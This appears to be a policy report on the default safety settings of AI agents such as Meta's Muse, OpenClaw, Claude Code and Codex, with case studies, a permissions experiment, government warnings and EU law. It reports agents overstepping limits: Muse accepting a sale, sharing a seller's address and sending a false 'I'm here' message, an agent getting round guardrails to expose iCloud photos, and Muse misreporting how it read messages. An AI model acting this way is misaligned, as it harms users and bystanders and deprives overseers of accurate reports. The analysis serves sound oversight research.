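Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026), but gave it much stricter defaults. Muse runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud, instead of on the user's computer. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a second agent, Sentinel, which runs on the same machine but apart from Muse. Sentinel is an automatic reviewer, in this report's terms. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it, and Sentinel asks the user when it needs her permission.

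Muse also checks with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. The user chooses how much access it has to each app, so she can let it read her mail but not send any. Muse can use her passwords without passing them to the model, and it can pay with a card number that works only once.

Users can remove some of these prompts but not others. In *Muse Now Available in the UK* (November 2026), Meta says that purchases need approval every time. For other tasks, the user can let Muse act without asking again and decide how long that permission lasts. She can also change how often Muse checks in with her. The prompt before an email is therefore a default that she can switch off.

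Meta put off the release in April to make Muse more secure. In the week of the launch, its employees were still reporting problems in internal posts seen by Reuters. According to Khaleej Times, one described an agent that was asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, then got around its guardrails and exposed someone's private iCloud photos.

### The keyboard sale

On 27 September, the technology YouTuber Matt Robb wrote on social media that Muse had "told people my address and agreed a lowball price". *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robb had let Muse spend the day handling his listings on Facebook Marketplace, a site for second-hand goods. One listing was for a Logitech keyboard.

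NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the sale from Robb's screenshots. The buyer received a pickup location and said he would come that evening between 8 and 10. He reached Robb's building at about 9:15 and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received the automatic reply "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

Muse apologized to the buyer from Robb's account and only then told Robb what had happened, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him, and Muse promised to comply. Robb's rule is a written instruction, like the one Summer Yue's agent saved after deleting her mail.

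The price is uncertain. Mint reports that Muse accepted $600, but NDTV Profit gives the listing price as CA$15, and Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user’s address, finalised a sale deal* also gives $15. A price of $600 would not be lowball for a small keyboard. Mint adds that a price was displayed incorrectly, which may explain the larger figure.

### What Robb had allowed

David Singleton, of Meta's Muse team, contacted Robb to investigate. Singleton wrote publicly that in similar cases Meta had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions" and that Muse had asked for permission correctly. According to Constantin, Robb disputed this and said that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there.

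Robb then went through the records with Meta's team and added that he had given Muse a standing permission. SMARTmania reports that Muse had asked him during setup whether it could message interested buyers, either once or permanently, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template containing the pickup address he had typed in. He had still expected Muse to ask him before it accepted a particular offer.

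Meta found no breach of its privacy controls, and according to Robb, it promised to explain the scope of the permission more clearly. Neither SMARTmania nor Mint prints the full wording of the prompt, so it is hard to judge how misleading it was. But Robb reviews technology for a living, so if he misunderstood it, many other people probably would too.

His permission covers some of Muse's actions better than others. He had entered his address for buyers to receive, so he could have expected Muse to send it, though perhaps not before he had agreed to a sale. Accepting an offer is different because, although it takes only a message, it commits the seller to a price and a meeting. The reply that he was at home was false, and permission to send messages doesn't make a false message acceptable.

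Arntz (2026), in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, describes the general risk that an agent will treat permission to reply as permission to disclose private information or commit its user to a meeting. Sentinel offers little protection against this. Meta says Sentinel checks Muse's actions against the permissions the user has granted, so if a permission is broader than the user realises, the actions it covers should still pass.

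Meta's finding can therefore be correct without settling whether the design is good. OpenClaw's maintainers take a similar position when they say that an attack that bypassed no boundary is not a vulnerability. Clearer wording would help if it told users that Muse may accept offers and arrange pickups at their homes. A stronger remedy would be for Muse to ask before every sale, as it does for purchases. Muse already asks before spending $15 of the user's money, and letting a stranger collect something from the user's home deserves at least as much care.

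A time limit, which Meta now describes as an option, wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because Robb discovered the mistake the same day he handed over his listings. He suggested marking automatic replies "Sent By Muse", which would have helped the buyer, who had no say in the permission and made a wasted trip because of it. The two men later sorted out the misunderstanding, and the buyer came back and bought something else.

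### An agent's account of its own permissions

In the same week, the journalist Jason Aten reported that Muse had read private messages on his Mac, although he had not turned on Full Disk Access, the macOS setting that lets a program read protected files. When he asked Muse how, it said it was syncing his notifications. Meta denied this in NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*. Singleton said that reading messages requires several separate permissions, that a bug in Muse could not bypass them, and that Muse's explanation was inaccurate.

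Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tested part of Meta's claim. He added code to his own Mac app, which runs without a sandbox like Muse, to try to read the message database, and macOS blocked it. He then tried through another program that might have had access, and macOS displayed a permission request that Aten would surely have noticed.

The test supports Meta, but it doesn't explain how Aten's messages reached Muse. Anyone with a Mac can check what macOS blocks, whereas Muse's answer to Aten was wrong by Meta's own account. As in Yue's case, a saved record is better evidence than the agent's explanation. Muse keeps a record of its actions and the permissions its user has approved.

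### Yan's experiment

Robb's case is a single misunderstanding. Yan ran an experiment on 4 and 5 August 2026 to test how people without a software background use permissions more generally. The research service UserTesting recruited adults in the United States and left out anyone who worked in the software industry. Participants received $10 for about 11 minutes. After exclusions, 113 of the 121 remained.

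Everyone supervised the same simulated agent through one day of 18 actions, with email and a calendar in the morning, a trip to the airport, and some tidying up in the evening. The day's stated goals required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning that nobody had asked for them, though they sounded fairly ordinary. Examples include buying travel insurance and reading recent bank transactions to help with the trip's budget.

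Participants used one of three designs:

- With approval of each action, the participant allowed or refused all 18.
- With automatic review, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant.
- With rules written in advance, the participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

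| | Approval of each action | Automatic review | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Participants in every group allowed most of the required actions, so the two stricter groups weren't simply refusing everything.

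The rules produced about 40% fewer prompts than approving each action but didn't reliably save time. The average saving was 13 seconds, with a confidence interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan expects the saving to grow over a longer period because people write their rules only once.

Unlike Claude Code's automatic review, which blocks actions itself, Yan's reviewer left the decision to the participant. It flagged all seven cases of overreach, but participants let almost half of them through. If it had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all of the overreach, but also three of the 11 required actions. The experiment therefore compares two ways of involving a person, and provides very little evidence about reviewers that decide alone.

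### Why the rules blocked so little

The 35 participants in the rules group wrote 140 rules, and 114 of them were "ask". Participants decided in advance in only 26 cases, choosing "allow" in 10 and "never" in 16. Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories.

The group faced 245 cases of overreach, seven for each person. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants received prompts for the other 199 and approved 133 of them. Overly permissive rules therefore accounted for only about one in ten of the 148 cases that went ahead.

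They also approved a larger share of the prompts they saw than the other groups did, for every one of the seven actions:

| Overreach | Approval of each action | Automatic review | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
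| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 pass to an airport lounge | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of this difference comes from who saw the prompts. People who disliked an action enough to choose "never" weren't prompted about it, so those who were prompted were probably more willing to approve. This can't explain the difference in overall blocking, which counts all 35 participants and all seven actions. The approval rates also still differ without the call to the airport, which most people would consider helpful, at 32%, 40% and 61%.

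Haste doesn't seem to be the reason either. The rules group spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with eight for people who approved each action, although the two groups saw different mixtures of actions. Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons, but perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, so a later prompt looked like a formality. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, which suggests that feeling in control is a poor guide to how much overreach a person stops.

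The preference for "ask" is easier to understand. Before the task, every participant judged two examples from each category. In the rules group, the two answers differed in 66 of 140 cases, and 53 of those became "ask" rules. Someone who would let an agent pay for a taxi but not for insurance can't express that in a single spending rule. In another 52 cases, the participant wanted the agent to ask in both examples, and 51 of those became "ask" rules.

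Mixed feelings are only part of the explanation. In 22 cases, people answered "allow" twice or "never" twice, yet only half of these led to the matching rule. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had previously said the agent should never take.

Private information shows most clearly how much a firm rule could have helped. None of the day's required actions involved it, so "never" would not have blocked any of them. Yet 23 of the 35 chose "ask", and then approved 32 requests to read bank records or messages. If those 23 people had chosen "never", the rules would have blocked about 53% of overreach, almost the same as automatic review. The participants couldn't have known this, because they wrote their rules before seeing the day's tasks. But the "never" rules that people did write blocked 11 required actions.

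### How far the result can be trusted

The experiment was a simulation, so nobody's real money or messages were at stake. Someone who approves a $25 lounge pass in a simulation might be much more careful with her own bank account, and the study can't show what happens after months of use. It also used only four categories. With finer choices, such as a spending limit or separate rules for friends and strangers, people might have written more rules that settled whether the agent could act.

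The designs differ in several ways, including how many prompts people saw, when they decided, and whether they had written anything beforehand. The experiment can therefore show that this version of rules did worse than approving each action, but not that writing rules makes people less careful.

Another weakness is that Yan didn't assign everyone at random. The first round left only 16 people in the rules group, so Yan recruited more for that group alone. The extra recruits didn't create the result, since the gaps were slightly larger in the original random sample, at 25.0 and 19.0 points. Yan had no access to an ethics board and ran the study without formal ethics review, although the participants consented and the simulation touched no real accounts.

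A real product would also have to work out which category each tool belongs to. In the experiment, people had checked the categories beforehand. Yan separately built a program that uses Claude Sonnet 5 to sort tools by their names, descriptions and accepted inputs. When Yan simulated "never" rules on 120 tools, many of them deliberately difficult, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked. A "never" rule would therefore need a more dependable control behind it.

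### Too broad a permission and too little decided

Robb made a decision in advance without understanding how much it covered, much like the developers who allowed every Python command in Claude Code. Yan's participants had almost the opposite problem. Most understood their rules well enough, but under those rules they still had to decide later, at a point when people turned out to be likely to say yes.

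Plain-language categories might not have helped Robb. In Yan's scheme, he would have chosen "allow" for sending or publishing information, which covers both answering a question about the keyboard's colour and accepting an offer. He needed a separate category for commitments, with its own prompt.

Such a prompt could have helped him even if he had approved it. If Muse had asked Robb whether a buyer could come between 8 and 10 that evening, he would have known to be at home or to suggest another time. Yan counts an approved action as a failure to block overreach, which is reasonable for someone's private messages, but when an action involves other people, the user also learns from the prompt what is about to happen.

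Yan proposes that products show examples of what a rule will cover before the user chooses it. This seems the most useful suggestion for both problems. The examples would have shown Robb that "Allow Always" included accepting offers, and shown people inclined to choose "ask" how often they would have to decide again. Yan also suggests that the agent could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one person. That would suit email better than Marketplace, where most buyers are strangers. A short countdown before a reversible action could work when the user is watching, but Robb had handed over his listings to avoid having to watch them.

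### The five questions, answered for Muse

These answers describe Muse between its release in September and November 2026, with the default settings.

1. What can it reach? Muse can use the apps its user connects and the open web. Facebook, Instagram and Threads connect automatically if her accounts are in the same Accounts Centre, Meta's page for managing linked accounts. It has a separate computer in the cloud, so it can't reach files on her own machine unless she gives it access.

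2. What does it do without asking? It searches, compares and plans, and it reads connected email to look for anything important. It asks before sending an email or buying something. After an answer like "Allow Always", it stops asking about that kind of task, except for purchases.

3. What checks it? Sentinel and the access settings for each app are enforced controls. Sentinel can stop an action the user hasn't permitted, but it is much less likely to notice that she misunderstood what she was permitting. Robb's new rule about pickups is only an instruction to the model.

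4. Can anyone stop it or undo what it has done? The user can watch Muse use the web and take over, and she can withdraw a permission or disconnect an app at any time. She can't make a stranger forget her address. Muse's record also shows what it plans to do next, which could give her some warning, but only if she looks at it.

5. Who can change the settings? The user can loosen most of them from within a prompt, though not the rule about purchases. Muse can ask her for more access. Meta can change the wording of the prompts and the defaults behind them, and other companies can refuse to let the agent in. Amazon, for example, has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, as Constantin reports.

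## Government warnings and the European rule on secure defaults

The vendors described so far chose their own defaults. During 2026, authorities in several countries issued warnings about OpenClaw, and some of these criticised its default settings. None of the warnings were binding on its developers. A European law will require secure defaults for many software products from December 2027.

### The warnings about OpenClaw

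The first warnings came from China. On 5 February 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned through its vulnerability database that OpenClaw faced elevated risks under default or improper configurations (CGTN, 2026). On 10 March, CNCERT, the country's computer emergency response team, published a stronger warning on WeChat. It described the default security configuration as "inherently weak" in The Hacker News's (2026) translation, or "extremely fragile" in China Daily's (2026). CNCERT reasoned that an attacker who gets in can easily take full control of the system, according to *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026).

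Three days later, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security also listed the default configuration among OpenClaw's risks. Zhao (2026) reports that the centre was mainly worried about the many installations that anyone could reach from the internet.

CNCERT's criticism was fair. By March a new installation required a login and ignored strangers, but an attacker who got past those checks, or who reached the agent through an email, still faced almost no limits. Some of the other advice was out of date or imprecise. A warning to industrial companies, carried by Huanqiu, said that leaving the default network setting unchanged could expose OpenClaw's control page to the internet, but on an ordinary computer that default accepted connections only from the same machine. *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a checklist from the Chinese university UCAS, says that the gateway's login is off by default,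 but that stopped being true of new installations on 30 January.

Authorities elsewhere said less about defaults. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) passes on CNCERT's assessment, so it isn't independent evidence for that assessment. *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WASOC), tells administrators to fix flaws in versions before v2026.1.29. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), dated 28 May, refers readers to another Singaporean agency's case study on deploying OpenClaw responsibly.

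The government warnings about OpenClaw were advisory. On 22 March, CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China published guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. The guidelines advise individuals to install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device, according to China Services Info's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*. Employers came closest to imposing a binding rule. Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* cites media reports that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies had warned staff against installing it on office devices. Meanwhile, several local governments were subsidising its use, according to TechRadar's *Chinese government cracks down on in-office OpenClaw use over potential security risks*.

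The warnings may have made some users more careful, but they didn't change the default for commands, which was still full access in October. Even the sandbox for untrusted code that OpenClaw 2.0 added in August was off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026).

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements": hardware and software, along with any remote processing by the manufacturer that the product needs to work. Annex I requires manufacturers to supply these products "with a secure by default configuration" and a way to reset them to their original state. A reset would help a Claude Code user who has built up a year of "don't ask again" rules and no longer knows what they allow.

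The one exception is that a manufacturer and a business user can agree on something else for a tailor-made product. Consumers can't waive the requirement, and a company that buys the standard version of an agent probably can't either. Sorena, in a commercial guide to the act, also reads the exception as narrow.

The act's 51 definitions don't cover what makes a default secure. The manufacturer assesses the product's risks, based on its intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable use", and then decides how the requirement applies. If it decides that a requirement doesn't apply, it has to justify this in its technical documentation. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves. Browsers are on a list of product types that need a stricter procedure, so OpenAI's Atlas would probably need one, but a coding agent doesn't obviously match any type on the list.

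Other parts of Annex I suggest what a secure default for an agent would have to do. Products must limit the ways an attacker can get in, reduce the impact of an incident, and protect data, commands and settings against changes "not authorised by the user". That wording fits the case of Summer Yue's inbox fairly well, since she had told the agent not to act, but is less suited to Matt Robb's keyboard sale, because he had given Muse a standing permission, even if he misunderstood it.

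The act also defines a vulnerability more broadly than OpenClaw's maintainers do, as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. This could include an agent's tendency to obey a stranger's email. Annex I also forbids supplying products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. That rule applies on the basis of the risk assessment, so it more plausibly requires the manufacturer to limit what a successful injection can do than to prevent injection entirely. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, so a literal reading of the rule might keep every agent that reads email off the market.

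### Dates and penalties

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The act enters into force, but most duties don't apply yet |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties, including the one on secure defaults |

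These dates were in force in May 2026. Two related measures appear not to change the rule on defaults. One sets out when authorities may delay passing on a vulnerability report, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881 supplementing Cyber Resilience Act*. The other is a provision on complying with the Cyber Resilience Act. Digital Policy Alert records that it was introduced with the 2026 changes to the EU's AI Act and took effect on 2 August.

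A product on the market before 11 December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Ordinary security fixes usually don't count as substantial modifications, but an update that loosened a default might, because the definition includes changes that affect compliance with Annex I. A vendor that left an old, weak default alone could stay outside the rule, though agents change so often that few vendors would manage this for long.

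A manufacturer that breaks the Annex I requirements faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €600 million, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €500 million. Authorities can also have a product withdrawn or recalled, which a large company may fear more than the fine.

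### A vendor, a volunteer project and a reseller

Anthropic and OpenAI would be manufacturers under the act for the coding agents they supply in the EU. The act covers even free products if a company supplies them as part of its business. Meta's Muse runs in the cloud, but if its app can't work without that cloud service, the act covers both the app and the service. An agent that people use only through a website may fall outside the act.

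Each company would have to defend its default in light of how people use the product. This could make permission prompts harder to defend than they seem. Anthropic has published findings on how people answer these prompts, so a manufacturer can hardly call careless approval unforeseeable. It would need either another control to back up the prompt or a good argument that the prompt is enough for the risks involved.

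A non-commercial open-source project has no duty to supply secure defaults. The act treats the supply of open-source software as non-commercial if its makers don't monetise it, even if they receive outside funding or publish regular releases. But a project could lose this status by selling support for profit, using the software to sell other services, or seeking a profit by accepting donations that exceed its costs. Whether OpenClaw qualifies therefore depends on its finances as well as its licence.

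A foundation that supports such a project may count as an "open-source software steward" if the software is meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some vulnerabilities, but they don't have to make the default configuration secure and can't be fined. Hosting software in an open repository doesn't by itself make someone a supplier, so ClawHub probably avoids the main duties as long as it isn't run as a business. A company that publishes a skill to attract paying customers could have duties that a hobbyist who shares one doesn't.

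A company that installs OpenClaw on small computers and sells them under its own brand as home assistants becomes the manufacturer. It has to meet the requirements for the whole product, including the parts that volunteers wrote. If it kept OpenClaw's command settings, it would have to explain why unrestricted commands are a secure default for a device that reads a family's email. It could hardly rely on the maintainers' assumption that the operator is trusted, because the risk comes from strangers who write to the family.

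Even a company that sold the software unchanged under OpenClaw's name would probably have to take on the manufacturer's duties in practice. Distributors must check that a product carries the CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU rules, and stewards aren't allowed to apply that marking.

The rule can therefore require a secure default when a program is sold but not when the same program is downloaded for free. This is a reasonable way to protect volunteers from fines, but OpenClaw spread mainly as a free download, so the rule could fail to protect many of the people CNCERT was worried about.

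### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces.

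The article describes problems like those seen with Yue's inbox and Claude Code's prompts. But knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. A provider could warn users about automation bias and still give them 50 prompts in a row, so the article's effect depends largely on whether authorities ask for evidence that the oversight works.

Article 14 also applies only to high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and systems used to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An assistant that sorts its owner's mail isn't normally high-risk, but it could become so if a company set it up to rank the job applications in that mailbox.

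These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Linklaters' *EU Digital Omnibus takeaways for financial services* explains that the European Commission proposed a 16-month delay. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, neither European law requires a vendor to ship an agent with a secure default or effective human oversight.

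### What neither law settles

Neither law settles whether an automatic reviewer counts as a secure default. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't prescribe a technology, so Anthropic could defend its reviewer on the grounds that it caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. An authority could reply that the reviewer still misses some overreach and that nothing limits the damage when it makes a mistake. Since the act also requires products to reduce the impact of incidents, a reviewer combined with a sandbox would be much easier to defend than a reviewer alone. European standards bodies could settle the question, because products that follow an officially recognised standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

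Article 14 requires people to oversee high-risk uses, so an automated reviewer can't replace them entirely. But it doesn't require a person to approve every action. A company could let the reviewer handle routine decisions and give a trained employee the power to stop the agent and reverse its actions. This may well be safer than asking the employee to approve hundreds of commands.

Responsibility is even less clear once a setting has been loosened. If the agent or an attacker changes the setting without the user's permission, the manufacturer may have failed in its duty to protect the configuration. If the user changes it herself, the product may still have been secure as supplied. But the manufacturer also has to consider foreseeable use, which for Claude Code plainly includes bypass mode. The act requires instructions that explain foreseeable misuse and how changes to the product can affect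 the security of data. It doesn't specify when a warning is enough to make the user responsible for the loss.

A separate directive on defective products, which the Cyber Resilience Act describes as complementary, makes manufacturers liable for damage even when they weren't at fault. It covers the loss of personal data that isn't used for work, so a person might have a claim if an agent destroyed her private mail. She would still have to show that the product was defective, and a court could reduce her compensation if her own carelessness contributed. A click on "Allow always" could support either side's case, because it shows that she agreed but perhaps also that the prompt didn't explain what she was agreeing to.

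### Whether to regulate defaults

The best argument for regulating defaults is that a default reaches everyone who installs the product. CNCERT can tell users to restrict OpenClaw's permissions, but each of them has to hear the advice, understand it and act on it. A secure default protects those who don't, and users who want different settings can still change it. It also protects people who had no say in the settings, such as the buyer who went to Robb's building or the colleagues whose messages are in a user's inbox.

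The main risk is that a rule will require the wrong safeguard. In 2025, a regulator might reasonably have required a person to approve every command. Anthropic's later experiment suggests that such a rule would have kept a weaker check in place than the reviewer that replaced human approval. Strict defaults can also backfire when people respond by removing every limit at once, as some Codex users did by choosing Full Access.

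These are good reasons not to write a particular prompt or sandbox into law, but they don't justify leaving defaults entirely to vendors. The Cyber Resilience Act avoids much of the problem by requiring a result without specifying the method. This makes the rule vague, however, and a vendor that gets to interpret a vague rule first will tend to conclude that its own product complies.

Publishing the reasoning behind a default that a vendor calls secure would help outsiders judge whether it protects the people who use it. Authorities can demand a manufacturer's risk assessment, but the act doesn't require the manufacturer to publish it. Regulators could require agent vendors to publish what the default lets the agent do without asking, how often its checks miss dangerous actions, and how many users switch those checks off. Anthropic has already released some of these figures voluntarily, so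 the requirement isn't unrealistic.

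## Why defaults favour convenience

In autumn 2026, a new user's agent might either run any command without asking or work inside a closed sandbox, depending on the product.

| Default configuration | What can it reach? | What does it do without asking? | What checks it? | Can anyone stop it or undo it? | Who can change the setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, October 2026 | Everything the user's account can reach, plus connected chat apps | Runs any command, changes files, schedules jobs | Approved senders and a login, but nothing between the model and the shell | The user can stop a task but not reverse it | User, maintainers and probably the agent |
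| Claude Code, before 14 August 2026 | The project folder, and much more through approved commands | Reads files | A permission prompt | The user can refuse each action; version control restores project files | User, administrator, Anthropic |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | The same | Edits project files, runs commands the reviewer allows | An automatic reviewer | The user can interrupt; version control restores project files | User, administrator, Anthropic |
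| Codex, November 2026 | Reads almost everything, writes to the project and temporary folders; commands have no network | Edits project files, runs local commands | A sandbox, with a prompt to go beyond it | The user can refuse exceptions; the sandbox protects the project's saved history | User, administrator, OpenAI |
| NemoClaw, October 2026 | Two folders and the listed addresses | Anything within those limits | A sandbox, with a prompt for each new address | The operator can refuse new addresses; original files stay outside | Operator, NVIDIA |
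| Muse, September to November 2026 | Connected apps, the web and its own computer in the cloud | Searches, plans, reads connected mail | An automatic reviewer, with prompts before emails and purchases | The user can take over or withdraw a permission | User (except for the purchase prompt), Meta |

### Where "few safeguards" holds

OpenClaw's command settings ship with few safeguards. OpenClaw tells users who keep its defaults that they are "in good shape", which is fair for the settings that keep strangers out. But it also notes that, by default, an agent with the messaging tool can send messages across all connected chat apps.

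In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, Li, Li and Li (2026) call this whole class of agents "insecure by default". They argue that such agents combine four properties that developers could manage separately: they read untrusted text, continue without waiting for approval, accept extensions, and have access to files and passwords. The argument is based on design rather than tests, and it is too broad. Codex and Claude Code have all four properties to some degree, yet both start with an enforced control on the shell. The default settings determine how much of the danger from these properties a new user faces.

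A product can also have few safeguards in one mode and strict ones in another. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found no way to set permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, and the agent used Gmail without asking. In ordinary chat, ChatGPT required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to turn this off.

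The claim that defaults favour convenience is wrong about Codex, NemoClaw and Muse. It is also wrong about the design of Claude Code's old default, although testers given similar approval prompts caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Users of these products usually lose their safeguards by changing a setting, for example by turning on bypass mode or Full Access, or by choosing NemoClaw's "Personal" tier or Muse's "Allow Always".

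Some of these changes are hard to reverse. Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw access to a folder in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. New sessions started without access, but old sessions still had access when the user reopened them.

They also found that the "Needs approval" setting in the Claude chatbot did not always require approval. With it selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the step as requiring no approval. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. Little was at stake, since a draft is easy to delete, but a user who wanted to be asked every time had no stricter option except blocking the tool.

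*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* covers a larger part of the market, with 21 products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let users write rules. These are counts of available features, some of which may be off when the user installs the product. Defaults varied widely. Aider, a coding agent, had no sandbox. Cursor edited files by itself but asked before running shell commands, and Google's Gemini CLI started in a restricted mode. According to the paper, OpenClaw denies actions by default at one layer. This is hard to reconcile with OpenClaw's May documentation, in which host commands run without approval.

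According to the paper, none of the 21 products checked whether an agent's actions matched the user's request, and it treats this agreement among vendors as evidence that people have to stay involved in approvals. The count was already doubtful in April, because Claude Code's optional reviewer made that check. Even if the count were right, vendors' choices may reflect what customers will tolerate rather than what protects them.

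### What a prompt costs and what it saves

One explanation for lax defaults is that people feel every interruption immediately, whereas harm is rare. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". Another found it exhausting to read each request. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third admitted that they had become less careful over time.

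A simple cost model shows when this impatience is reasonable. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *d* the chance that the check catches it, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of asking. A prompt pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and costs the user $5,000. Suppose also that answering a prompt takes five seconds of her time at $60 an hour, or about $0.083. These values are invented, but Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers supplies some for *d*:

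| Who checks the action | Catch rate (*d*) | Average loss prevented per action |
|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.025 |
| Testers on average | 13.6% | $0.068 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | $0.085 |
| Claude Code's automatic reviewer | 89% | $0.445 |

With these values, a prompt costs the average tester about a cent and a half more than it saves. Prompts roughly break even early in a session, but after 50 of them, each one costs more than three times what it saves. A user who switches them off at that point is being reasonable, because she was too tired for her clicks to protect much.

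If a check took the same five seconds but caught 89% of harmful actions, it would save more than five times the value of that time. The reviewer is cheaper still, because it usually takes none of the user's time. Its main costs are computing and false alarms. If it wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and each block takes a minute of the user's time, the false alarms add about $0.004 per action. Anthropic describes the extra computing as small and stopped charging most subscribers for it in August.

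The model also shows why experience can mislead people. A user whose agent takes 100 actions a day with no checks has about a 74% chance of getting through a month without harm. Most people who turn off their prompts will therefore see no harm in the first few weeks and conclude that the prompts were unnecessary, much as Summer Yue came to trust her agent after using it on a test inbox. In the survey, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable.

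But the model uses one average for everything from reading a file to deleting a database, so it doesn't justify removing prompts altogether. Suppose a vendor asks about only one action in 100, and those actions include half of the harmful ones. The chance that a prompted action is harmful rises to one in 200, and a prompt shown to even the average tester then prevents $3.40 of loss, about 40 times its cost. She might also catch a larger share of the harmful actions she is asked about, since she would see far fewer prompts.

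*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes an experimental system, RTBAS, that asks for approval only when an action looks risky. In controlled tests, it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%, yet none of the 21 products had adopted it. These results may not hold with real users, but they suggest that vendors had options besides constant prompts and no prompts.

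Practitioners also seem to want limits on agents. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment. Most would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%) or to the administrator account (56.1%). OpenClaw's default has no isolation, and even Codex's broad read access includes files containing keys that many respondents would refuse to share.

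The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so they may be less strict in practice than they say. But over half wanted finer control over what the agent can reach, and one said that if it were restricted to chosen folders, they wouldn't have to watch it constantly. A default setting can limit access in this way without any prompts. The annoyance of interruptions therefore explains why users and vendors dislike prompts, but not why a vendor would leave a sandbox off.

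### Competition on completed work

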